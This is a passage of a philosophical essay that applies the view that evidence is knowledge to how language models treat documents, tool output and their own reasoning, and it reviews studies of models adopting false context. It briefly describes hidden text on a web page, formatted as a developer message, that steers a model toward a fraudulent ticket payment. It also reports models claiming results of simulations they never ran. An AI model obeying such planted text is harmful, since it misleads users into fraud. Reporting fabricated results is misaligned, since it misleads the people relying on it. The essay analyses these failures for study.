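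Philosophers also disagree about what a hearer needs in order to gain knowledge from testimony. Reductionists say she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. A model trained only on text would struggle to meet this condition, because nearly everything it has learned about which sources are reliable came from other people's texts. It might get some independent reasons by checking a site's figures against its own calculations. Without such reasons, on the reductionist view, it could know what a page says but couldn't come to know that the page's claims are true by trusting it.

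Critics of reductionism object that, if it were true, a three-year-old couldn't learn anything from her parents' word. Non-reductionists, including Williamson, hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have reason not to. Their critics say this permits gullibility. Lackey imagines that you find a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be odd just to believe it.

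Together with E=K, the non-reductionist view implies that a model could gain evidence from every good page it believes. That may be too generous to a model that believes everything. Lackey also describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but he would have done so even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving.

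Some models look somewhat like Quinn. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave the false answer at least 97% of the time. When he warned them on a sample of 100 questions that the document might contain errors, and told them to use their own knowledge, they gave it only 6–12% of the time. Quinn would have ignored the warning, so the comparison doesn't fit these three models well. It fits DeepSeek V3 better, since that model still gave the false answer 71% of the time after the warning.

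Whether a trusting reader learns anything also depends on her surroundings. Many philosophers think a belief is knowledge only if it is safe. *Unreasonable knowledge* (Lasonen Aarnio 2010) gives a rough definition on which a belief is safe if the thinker couldn't easily have held a relevantly similar false belief. Suppose a model believes every page it reads. If its search tool returns only pages from museum archives that staff have checked, the model could hardly have got a false date, so its true beliefs are safe. If the tool searches the open web, where wrong dates are common, the same model reading the same correct page could easily have believed a false one. So a developer may be able to give a model more evidence by improving its search tool, without changing the model.

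### Users, tools, planted text and the model's own reasoning

Users know some things better than anyone else. If a user truthfully writes that she is allergic to penicillin, the model can learn this from her and should take it into account for the rest of the conversation. If she writes that she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model can learn that she thinks so, which helps it give a useful correction. A model that agrees with her out of politeness treats what she said as evidence, when its evidence is only that she said it. An instruction such as "Answer in French" is neither true nor false, so it can't be evidence, but the model can know that the developer asked for French.

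A tool's result is more like an instrument reading than testimony, because a calculator presumably doesn't know anything. Lasonen Aarnio mentions someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. That person's belief is true but not safe, so it isn't knowledge. Similarly, if a tool returns last week's saved price for a train ticket and the price hasn't changed, the model's answer is right, but the price isn't part of its evidence. A program that correctly calculates a sum can give the model knowledge of the answer, just as we can learn the time from a working clock.

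Attackers also plant text for models to find. Suppose someone hides a sentence on a web page stating that the museum has moved and that visitors should pay for tickets at a new address. If this is false, it can't be evidence for anyone. But the fact that the page contains the sentence can be useful evidence, because hidden text about payments makes it probable that somebody is trying to cheat visitors. An attacker may also format the sentence as a message from the developer. A model that obeys it then has a false belief about who is speaking, whether or not it believes anything false about the museum.

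Pages can also mislead a model without being attacks. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou 2024) mentions headlines about Google's AI search summaries, which advised people to eat rocks and put glue on their pizza, presumably because the search had found mistaken or satirical pages. If a page is joking, even "The page recommends eating rocks" is false, so a model that reads the joke literally doesn't know that either.

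The last kind of text in the window is the model's own, such as its written reasoning. Williamson argues in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence* that evidence can grow without new outside input. In his example, he sees someone who looks vaguely familiar and realises only some minutes after leaving that she was John's sister. His evidence grows at that moment, though he is no longer looking at her. Similarly, a model's evidence can grow while it reasons, if the sentence it writes expresses something it has just come to know.

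But this, too, depends on the world. In another example Williamson discusses, you learn that white smoke is coming from a chimney of the Sistine Chapel, the traditional signal that the cardinals have elected a pope. You conclude that there is a new pope, and if all is well, you know that there is. If a disaffected Swiss Guard had let off the smoke while the election was still going on, you would have drawn the same conclusion, but it would not have been knowledge.

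A model that reads about the smoke and writes "There is a new pope" might be in either position, and so might every later step that relies on this sentence. If the sentence is false, the model could still use as evidence the fact that it wrote the sentence. That would give it no independent reason to believe there is a new pope, because it based the sentence on the smoke.

### Text that makes no difference to the answer

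Text in the context window sometimes has no effect on a model's answer, and that may be right if the text is irrelevant or the model already knows the information in it. If the model already knows a date, a second page that gives the date can't raise its probability, which is already 1.

In other cases a model misses something, such as a sentence far into a long contract. If nothing about the sentence stays available to the model, then the model doesn't know what the sentence says, and under E=K it isn't evidence, like the file that the historian read and forgot. So the more carelessly a model reads, the less evidence it has, and the easier it is for its answers to fit that evidence. If E=K excuses careless reading in this way, that is a flaw in the theory.

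Williamson can again appeal here to good cognitive dispositions, which include a tendency to gather evidence. Gathering it may take no more effort than "just reading the page in front of you". Simion similarly treats resistance to easily available evidence as epistemic malfunctioning. So we can still criticise the careless model, though for failing to gather evidence rather than for ignoring it.

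Williamson adds that nobody can look into everything, and that how much evidence we should gather depends on what is at stake. In his example, a secretary who idly leafs through the job applicants' CVs is less negligent than the man who reads them just as carelessly, because she has no part in the decision. Likewise, a model that overlooks a clause in a contract has done worse if the user is about to sign it than if she wanted a one-line summary.

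A model can also take in a sentence without using it. Sun and colleagues told their models to answer questions from a passage alone and ignore what they believed. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored answer than when the two agreed. Contradictions had little effect on the copying task, so the models could evidently find the sentence. If a model knows what the passage says and has to report it, a different answer goes against its evidence. Asking the model directly what the passage says is a simple first step in telling careless reading from failure to use what it has read.

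### How reading can leave a model with less evidence

Researchers sort what they call knowledge conflicts into three kinds. A passage may contradict what the model has stored, two passages may contradict each other, or the model's stored information may be inconsistent. Under E=K, none of these is a conflict between pieces of evidence, because only truths can be known and truths are consistent with one another. If one page gives 1935 and another gives 1953, at most one of the dates can be evidence. The model can still know that the first page says 1935 and the second says 1953, and those two facts are consistent even though they can support different conclusions about the date.

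If the model has no reason to prefer one page over the other, it probably doesn't know the date, even if it happens to believe the right one. The page with the wrong date then keeps the model from gaining knowledge from the other.

Suppose training left a model with the false belief that the museum opened in 1953, and it now reads the genuine page that gives the correct date, 1935. Because the old belief was false, it was never knowledge and so never evidence, and it doesn't count against the page. The model may know facts that favour 1953, such as that several travel sites give that year, and if these are strong enough they could stop it from gaining knowledge from the page. If they aren't, and the model believes the page, it gains the correct date as evidence without losing any evidence it had.

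The model's own false belief could also keep it from knowing the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describe "psychological defeaters", which are beliefs or doubts that count as defeaters simply because the hearer has them. If such defeaters exist, a model that gives the right year but still doubts the page may not yet know the year.

A false document can reduce a model's evidence. This time the model knows from training that the museum opened in 1935. It then reads a convincing forgery of the museum's history that gives 1953, and it changes its mind. If knowledge requires belief, the model no longer knows the 1935 date, so that date is no longer part of its evidence. The 1953 date is false, so it can't replace the old one. At best, the model now knows that the page gives 1953. If it hasn't formed that thought, it has strictly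 less evidence about the museum's date than before it read the page.

But the weights haven't changed, so in a new conversation without the forgery, the model will presumably answer 1935 again. A person who has been talked out of a true belief doesn't usually get it back when the conversation ends. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a model's evidence is without saying which conversation we mean, since a model talking to a thousand people at once may have a thousand different bodies of evidence.

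Suppose instead that the model reads the forgery and sticks to 1935. Most epistemologists would say that it may still lose its knowledge. Lasonen Aarnio gives two standard examples. Suzy sees that an object is red and knows it. A highly reliable authority then tells her, wrongly, that the object is lit by a red light that would make anything look red. Fred puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag. He then draws ten thousand times, putting the ball back each time, and always gets the red one. The black ball is in the bag throughout, so the probability of this was 1 in 2^10,000. On the usual view, Suzy no longer knows that the object is red, and Fred no longer knows that the bag contains a black ball, even if they keep believing it.

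Without defeat of this kind, E=K would seem to justify stubbornness. *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle* (Ye 2015) discusses a puzzle that Gilbert Harman presented. If you know something, you can infer that any evidence against it is misleading, and so apparently you can ignore it. A similar puzzle arises for probabilities under E=K, because what you know has a probability of 1 and conditionalising on a new proposition can't lower it. A model that knew when the museum opened would then be right to dismiss every page that gave another date, however good the source.

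The usual solution is that the new information can destroy the knowledge, and the certainty with it. Williamson's theory allows this. He denies that evidential probabilities change only by conditionalisation, because we can lose knowledge, and so evidence, as well as gain it.

Lasonen Aarnio disagrees with the usual verdict. She argues that if Suzy keeps her belief on the same basis, it is as safe as it was before, since she saw the object in normal light and couldn't easily have got its colour wrong. So she may still know that it is red. But even if she does know, she is unreasonable, because a policy of sticking to one's beliefs whenever a reliable authority contradicts them will often lead to error.

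These two positions differ on a model that reads the forgery and still answers 1935. On the usual view, its answer goes beyond its remaining evidence. On Lasonen Aarnio's, the date can still be part of its evidence, so the answer may fit the evidence perfectly, but the model has a bad disposition. The difference is hard to test because the model gives the same answer either way. But both sides can agree that we should criticise a model that would keep its answer whatever the source, and that we can test for this by giving it better and better sources.

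Williamson also warns against concluding too quickly that knowledge has gone. In an example he takes from Colin Radford, an examinee gives correct answers about English history that he learned in lessons he has completely forgotten. In Williamson's version, it is extremely improbable on the examinee's evidence that he ever had such lessons, yet he may well know the answers. Williamson admits that some philosophers will deny this, and he gives other arguments that such knowledge is possible. A model that can't report where it learned a date is in a similar position. A page can make it doubtful whether the model knows the date without showing that it doesn't.

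Defeat can also affect one thinker and not another. In another of Lackey's examples, Persia's eye doctor wrongly tells her that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. The doctor's warning arguably prevents Persia from knowing that there was a badger, but Fred, who hasn't heard about the drops, can come to know it from her. Similarly, one model might read a mistaken warning that a database is corrupt, ignore it and pass on a correct figure from the database to a second model that hasn't seen the warning. The second model could then know the figure even though the first doesn't.

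### What experiments on conflict measure

Many researchers have given a model a text that contradicts its stored answer. Their results are hard to compare, partly because some researchers check whether the model's response is true and others check whether it matches the text. Neither check shows directly whether the model has responded well to its evidence.

Wu and colleagues tested how models respond to documents that contain false answers. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news and other subjects, each with a document that contained the answer. They asked six models each question without the document, then asked again with a version of the document in which the answer had been changed. A dose might become a tenth of the correct one or ten times as large, and a name like Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface.

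When its first answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus, the most accurate of the six models, did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both switched to its answer about 90% of the time. All six models date from 2024 and have successors.

A model can do badly on this test while following its evidence. The pages about doses came from a reference work that clinicians use widely, so a model that recognised such a page and adopted a wrong dose from it would have been misled but not unreasonable. A model's correct first answer may also have been a lucky guess, in which case the model lost no evidence by abandoning that answer.

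Two of the patterns do suggest that models respond somewhat to evidence. Models were less likely to adopt a changed answer the further it was from the truth and the more confident they had been in their first answer. Depending on the subject, a 10-point rise in the probability of the first answer lowered the adoption rate by 1 to 4.5 points. A good reasoner would show both patterns, because an absurd figure is a reason to doubt the page and a confident answer is more likely to be knowledge.

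Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) also recorded whether answers and assertions were correct in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics, each preceded by one or two assertions about the answer, attributed to the user or to a document. When a model's own answer was wrong, it adopted a correct assertion 78–90% of the time on average, but it kept a correct answer against a wrong assertion only 31–41% of the time. Li and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable".

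Li and colleagues isolated the effect of attribution by wording the assertions the same way whether they attributed them to a user or a document. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, assertions attributed to a document had more influence than those attributed to a user. With more natural wording, the difference almost disappeared. No real user or document was behind the assertions in these tests, and both were equally likely to be right, so the attribution gave no good reason to prefer either, though in real use it often would.

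For the mathematics questions, a model can work out the answer itself. If it does so correctly and knows the result, somebody's bare assertion of a different number is a very weak reason to give up that answer.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of right and wrong assertions. Afterwards, it kept its right answers against wrong assertions 67% of the time, up from 18%, but accepted right corrections only 65% of the time, down from 92%. Part of the improvement therefore came from accepting outside claims less often in general.

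Jeripity Venkata measured only whether a model followed the text. He attributes some of the contradictory results in earlier research to differences in set-up. In one older experiment, which swapped new names into existing passages so that they no longer made good sense, models kept to their stored answers about 47% of the time. In another, which used fluent passages written for the purpose, models followed the text about 96% of the time. His own tests varied what came with the false sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The two columns with instructions come from the sample of 100 questions.

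| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instructions had the largest effect, and the distinction between content and report explains why this needn't be a fault. A user who asks for an answer based only on the document wants to know what the document says. An answer that repeats the document's false claim is then a true report of what it says, and the model has that report as evidence. A user who asks for the model's own knowledge wants to know about the world, so the model can answer the two questions differently without any change in its beliefs. The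 figures for the false sentence alone are harder to interpret, because a user who writes a statement and then a question may want the model to take the statement for granted.

More troublingly, all five models stuck to their stored answers more often after they had stated them. If a model knows who directed a film, it knew this before saying so, and its own answer in the context window adds no evidence about the film. Some of the difference may be due to the wording, since the prompt also announced that a new source disagreed when the models had already stated their answers.

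All five models were also more likely to keep their original answers when the subject was famous. Claude followed the false sentence 95% of the time for the most obscure third of the questions and 72% of the time for the most popular third. This difference would be sensible if models know more about famous subjects, as they probably do.

To find out whether a false sentence takes away some of a model's evidence, we would have to look only at questions whose answers the model knew. Without the false sentence, Claude got only 52% of the questions right and GPT-5.5 got 62%, so the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. Jeripity Venkata did separate right answers from wrong ones in a version that reminded the models of their earlier answers in a single message. Llama followed the false sentence 83% of the time when its earlier answer had been wrong and 57% when it had been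 right. GPT-5.5 followed it 98% of the time in both cases. If GPT-5.5 believed the sentences, it lost some knowledge by accepting unsupported claims with no particular source.

Models tend to rely too much on either their memory or the documents they are given, so one might try to adjust the balance. *Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu et al., 2026) introduces a control for this. On a small Llama model, it could set the share of answers that came from memory anywhere between 9.9% and 71.9%, compared with 42.1% without the control. But no fixed setting can make a model follow its evidence, because stored claims and claims in documents are both sometimes knowledge and sometimes errors. The paper also presents a version that adapts to how confident the model is in each source, which is more promising as long as the model is more confident when it knows than when it doesn't.

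Besides copying, Sun and colleagues had models answer questions from the passage alone, from memory alone, or from both, and they scored each task differently. They scored passage-only answers for faithfulness to the passage, and memory-only answers for agreement with what the model had consistently said before, whether or not it was true. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on the memory-only questions when the passage agreed with its earlier answers, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted them, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Since the model had been told to ignore the passage, it failed the task. But a plausible passage can also defeat what a reader knew before, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong to follow the passage as evidence.

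Truth and faithfulness to a passage are easy to confuse, even for graders. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o had to check whether an answer matched a reference answer. The question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer being checked also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to apply motor oil to the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong.

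When a model had to draw on two conflicting sources, either its memory and a passage or two passages, Sun and colleagues expected it to give both answers and explain that they conflict. If E=K is true, a reader who can't tell which source is right should do something close to this, because she knows only what the two sources report. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when given two plausible passages.

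Repeating a passage also swayed the models. With two passages, repetition raised the share of errors in which models gave only the contradicting answer from 23% to 48%. A second copy of the same page provides no independent support, so it should have made no difference.

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, came closest to testing whether models respond to evidence. They collected 2,380 facts that had changed in 2025, such as which team a baseball player plays for, and a similar number that don't change, such as where he was born. When a player moves to another team, a model trained earlier can no longer know that he plays for the old one, because that is now false. The model's evidence shrinks even though its weights and context window stay the same. A passage that names the new team then gives it the chance to learn where he plays now. A passage that gives him a new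 birthplace should make it suspicious, because a birthplace can't have changed since the model was trained.

Wallat and colleagues gave six reasoning models true passages about facts that had changed and false passages about facts that don't change. The models correctly answered 52–83% of the questions about changed facts, but they adopted the false answer on 58–94% of the questions about unchanging facts. These scores measure whether the answers were true, and the models hadn't known all the unchanging facts beforehand.

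Wallat and colleagues had another model check whether the models' written reasoning used the difference between the two kinds of fact. For the unchanging facts, GPT-OSS-120B considered in 79% of cases whether the fact could change, but used this to settle the conflict in only 3.5% of cases. A smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, noticed the conflict in only 17% of cases, although it had answered half of the questions correctly without the passage.

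Telling the models to consider whether the answer could change made them write about that question more, but it didn't help them resist the false passages. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer 33.6% of the time without the instruction and 33.9% with it. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer, so these figures may miss some use of the information. If they don't, the larger model often had a relevant truth available, that birthplaces don't change, but answered as though it didn't have it.

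## How should a model's updating be judged if its evidence is what it knows?

Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.2 that the museum opened in 1935, reads a page that gives that year, and ends with a credence of 0.69. To say whether it updated well, we need to know what its credence should have been. Under E=K that depends on what the model knows after reading, which we can't tell from the page alone.

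The evidential probability of a hypothesis h is

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

where e is the conjunction of everything the thinker now knows and P is the initial probability function. Williamson uses this to measure how much support a hypothesis has. To judge a model with it, we also have to assume that a good thinker's credences match its evidential probabilities.

The formula doesn't include what the thinker believed a moment ago, whereas conditionalisation starts from the thinker's previous probabilities. As long as a thinker only gains knowledge, both methods give the same evidential probabilities, because learning two facts one after the other has the same effect as learning both at once. The methods give different probabilities when the thinker loses knowledge, so Williamson accepts conditionalisation only for periods in which the thinker loses none.

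Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* discusses a family of rules on which thinkers go back to some such initial function each time they update. He finds versions from the 1950s onwards and counts Williamson's among them. He takes these rules seriously partly because they correct mistakes. Suppose that pages of a certain kind give 1935 with a probability of 0.9 if that is the right year and 0.1 if it isn't. One such page should raise a model's probability for 1935 from 0.2 to 0.69, and a second, independent one should raise it to 0.95. If a model overreacts to the first page and jumps to 0.95, then conditionalises on the second page from there, it ends at 0.994 and never corrects its mistake. If it instead goes back to the initial probabilities and conditionalises on both pages, it ends at 0.95, as it should. Going back to the initial probabilities is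 the better standard for long conversations, in which a model may misjudge something early on.

### One page, three standards

If the model knows neither the date nor what the page says, perhaps because it overlooked the sentence, the evidential probability of 1935 stays at 0.2. If it knows only that the page gives 1935, the probability is

P(1935 | page) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

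If it knows that the museum opened in 1935, that proposition is part of e, and the probability is 1.

| What the model knows | Evidential probability of 1935 | A credence of 0.69 is |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the date nor what the page says | 0.2 | far too high |
| Only that the page gives 1935 | 0.69 | right |
| That the museum opened in 1935 | 1 | too low |

The tokens in the context window are the same in all three rows, and finding out that the page is right wouldn't tell us which row applies.

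One model can also pass through all three rows. In his reply to Dunn, Williamson separates the moment when a thinker learns E from the later moment when she accepts the conclusion A and so comes to know it. With Dunn's numbers, the evidential probability of A goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1. A model that reasons in writing might note that the page gives 1935 and conclude some lines later that the museum opened that year. The right credence in the 1935 opening would be 0.69 at the first point and 1 at the second.

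The last step is harder to accept here than in Williamson's example. If there is really a 31% chance of error after reading such a page, a model that simply believed these pages would often be wrong, and I doubt it could gain knowledge that way. Williamson would answer that knowledge also depends on favourable circumstances, which the earlier probabilities needn't reflect. That is plausible for a jump from 0.9 to 1, but a jump from 0.69 would depend much more on the circumstances, and I expect the model would need better grounds for belief, such as recognising the page as the museum's own.

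### When a model loses evidence

Defeat is one way of losing evidence that conditionalisation can't describe. Suppose a model knows from the museum's page that it opened in 1935, then reads a forged history that gives 1953, and no longer knows the date. It still knows what each page says. Assume that 1953 also had an initial probability of 0.2 and that the forgery looks as reliable as the real page. Then we have:

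- 1935: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018
- 1953: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018
- any other year: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006

The evidential probability of 1935 is now 0.018 / 0.042, or about 0.43, so a model whose confidence drops from near certainty to 0.43 has updated correctly.

Next, suppose a summary replaces the conversation and leaves out the forgery. If the model still knows that the first page gave 1935, the evidential probability goes back up to 0.69, although nobody has told it anything new about the museum. This looks like a defect in the rule, since whoever writes the summary can raise or lower the standard by choosing what to omit. A defender of E=K can reply that the credence is right given the knowledge the model has left, and that the fault is in losing the rest. Williamson says that knowledge is comparatively easy to acquire and store, so a good cognitive system should presumably hold on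 to it. If the model wrote the summary, we can criticise it for the omission.

A summary can also preserve all the relevant evidence and still change how a model behaves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed this with coin tosses. If every possible bias of the coin is equally probable at first, then after k heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is

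(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A list of 64 outcomes and a sentence stating the totals support the same predictions, because only the totals matter. Under E=K this holds even for a model that hasn't counted the outcomes, because the totals follow logically from the list.

The prediction alone doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first figure to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. So Li and colleagues added new tosses, usually 16, and calculated how many tosses the old belief was worth:

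w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final prediction still depends on the old tosses, and S is how strongly it depends on the new ones. For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses count as 64 tosses. In nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, they counted as 20 to 53 tosses as a list and 9 to 151 as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

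When three of these models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. So a model that changes its mind more easily after its context has shrunk may have lost evidence, in which case the change may be right, or it may be misusing evidence it still has.

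Developers can also change a model's opinion without giving it any evidence. Li and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding numbers to a model's internal activity. Their steering made models predict as if they had seen more heads. In two models with 8 billion parameters, at most 12% and 24% of the effect remained after 16 real tosses, compared with over 40% for opinions that came from real tosses. An unrelated passage about a library left the effect in place. Li and colleagues present this as a warning that steered beliefs may not last. By the standard of E=K, though, the steered opinion never had any support, so a model that quickly gives it up is doing better than one that keeps it. In one version of the test, Qwen3.8-27B did worse by this standard, keeping 40% of the steered opinion but only 29% of the one based on real tosses.

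Overwriting the weights can also remove evidence. Suppose a developer edits a model that knew the 1935 date so that it answers 1953. The edit gives the model no proposition to conditionalise on. Under E=K, we recalculate the probability of the 1935 date from whatever the model still knows, which will often be a good deal. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Roi Cohen and colleagues that changes to an edited fact fail to carry over to the facts that depend on it. If the model still knows that the museum celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1985, its evidence still favours 1935 very strongly, whatever it now answers. If the edit instead replaces a falsehood with a truth that the model comes to know, the model goes against its evidence when it fails to draw the consequences.

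Further training may spread a new fact more successfully. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), trained small models from scratch on an invented language that only describes the order of objects. If a comes before b and b before c, then a must come before c. After the initial training, the models' credences broke such rules. The models then trained on texts they had generated themselves. Their credences became more consistent, and new facts spread through them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The models were tiny and their one subject was very simple, so the result only shows that further training can have this effect.

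### Why counting pages doesn't work

Williamson warns against thinking of evidence as weights on a pair of scales, where a second item in favour of a hypothesis always strengthens the case. His number device is a counterexample, since each of its two reports alone made it 25/26 probable that the number was odd, but together they ruled that out.

The same can happen with documents. Suppose a damaged plaque shows that a museum opened either between 1930 and 1934 or in 1940, and a damaged letter shows that it opened either between 1935 and 1939 or in 1940. If every year is equally probable at first, each document alone makes it 5/6 probable that the museum opened in the 1930s. A model that counts documents would find two in favour of the 1930s and none against, but together the documents show that the museum opened in 1940.

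Copied pages are a more common problem. Two independent pages that give 1935 should raise a model's probability for that date from 0.2 to 0.95, but if the second page copies the first, the probability should stay at the 0.69 it reached after the first page. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested cases between independence and copying. They gave four commercial models 2,976 invented problems. In each problem, two sources made three reports each about a yes-or-no question, and any single report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt explained how far reports from the same source shared their errors, so the right answer could be calculated exactly.

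Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three when their errors are independent, as one when they are in effect copies, and as 1.70 and 1.27 at two levels in between. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at both intermediate levels. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the reports too much weight at every level, and counted three copies as 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna moved too little from the starting probability. The two accurate models reasoned before answering and the other two didn't, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

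Shao and colleagues also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the errors were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. The instruction also made Haiku's answers worse when the errors were independent, but it improved them when the reports were copies. A fixed rule about sources can't replace knowledge of how the reports came about, which is also part of the evidence under E=K.

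### What tests of Bayesian updating show

Usually nobody can calculate the correct update, so researchers check whether a model's updates are consistent with its own probabilities. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues used token probabilities to measure how probable a model found two rival hypotheses, and how probable it found a piece of evidence given each one. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate how far the odds between the hypotheses should move, and compared this with how far the odds moved when the evidence was in the prompt.

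They did this for 6,460 cases and five families of models. The correlation between the expected and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, which has nearly 15 billion parameters. But every model changed its odds too little. Even in the best case, the log odds changed by only about 0.48 times as much as they should have. If the museum page should multiply the odds of 1935 by nine, such a model would multiply them by about 2.9 and end at a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.69. The correlation can still be high because it doesn't depend on whether the changes are the right size.

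Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and mathematics, and gave them passages that were correct, irrelevant, false or right by luck. Correct passages raised the models' stated confidence, as they should. Irrelevant passages, taken from other questions, lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on the science questions from 85% to 71%, though they should have made no difference. False passages about the mathematics problems raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

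The lucky passages matter most for E=K. For the mathematics problems, they contain faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer, so a reader who accepted the answer for that reason wouldn't know it, and it wouldn't be part of her evidence. With these passages, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 8% to 84%, and its confidence rose to 99%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24% to 54%, but its confidence fell from 92% to 83%, which may be a sign that it detected the bad reasoning. Kim and colleagues conclude that on the whole the models handled such evidence poorly. Both models date from 2024.

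More recent tests have found other departures from Bayes' rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), weak evidence presented after strong evidence sharply lowered the probability of a conviction. If a thinker knows both items, their order can't affect the evidential probability, since "e1 and e2" is the same conjunction as "e2 and e1". *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the correlation measure to games and found that models' updating became less Bayesian as play went on. Under E=K, this could again mean that the models misused what they knew, or that they no longer knew what had happened in the early rounds. Jiang and Efroni's *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a series of observations, but not reliably better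 at using it to predict what came next.

Reasoning and tools greatly improve models' updating. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes and experiments, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and had them identify an unknown protein. Without reasoning, every model tested ended up far from the correct probabilities. With reasoning, the models' answers were close to exact in the simpler version of the task. The harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on it when it could only reason, and the models tended to report results of simulations they had never run. Such reports aren't evidence, because they are false. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

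These tests measure how probable a model finds a hypothesis given some text. E=K also uses a conditional probability, P(h | e), but in these tests the researchers choose e. When a prompt truthfully describes an invented set-up, as with the proteins or the coin, a model that can know things at all could know everything it needs, so a wrong answer is a failure to follow its evidence. When a passage is false, the same calculation shows only what the passage would support if it were true. A model could get every conditional probability right and still believe every forged page it reads. Tests that start from a model's own probabilities, as *BASIL* does, also can't show that those probabilities are unreasonable.

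One test may even conflict with E=K. The test in *Martingale Score* (2025) relies on the fact that a thinker who conditionalises can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction. In the museum example, the page has a 26% chance of giving 1935, which would raise the probability to 0.69, and a 74% chance of giving another year, which would lower it to about 0.03. The weighted average is 0.2, where the model started. If a model's updates are predictable from its earlier opinions, for example because it always ends up more confident in whatever it already favoured, it isn't updating as it should.

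Suppose the model learns the date whenever the page is right, and learns only what the page says whenever it is wrong. There is an 18% chance that the page correctly gives 1935, which takes the evidential probability to 1, and an 8% chance that it wrongly gives 1935, which takes it to 0.69. These two outcomes alone bring the average to about 0.235, already above the prior of 0.2. The usual result fails because it assumes that the possible bodies of evidence exclude one another. Here they don't, since what the model learns when the page wrongly gives 1935 is also true when the page is right. A defender of E=K therefore can't treat every violation as proof that a model has gone against its evidence. A critic can reply that this is strange, because merely deciding to read the page shouldn't make 1935 more probable.

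### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), argues that no amount of training can make a language model's stated probabilities consistent. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that a model is torn between three views of how likely they are:

| View | Probability the model gives the view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
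| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will answer 30% for A and 40% for B. It should then answer 70% for "A or B", but it will answer 30%, because two of the views agree on that figure and together have a probability of 0.6.

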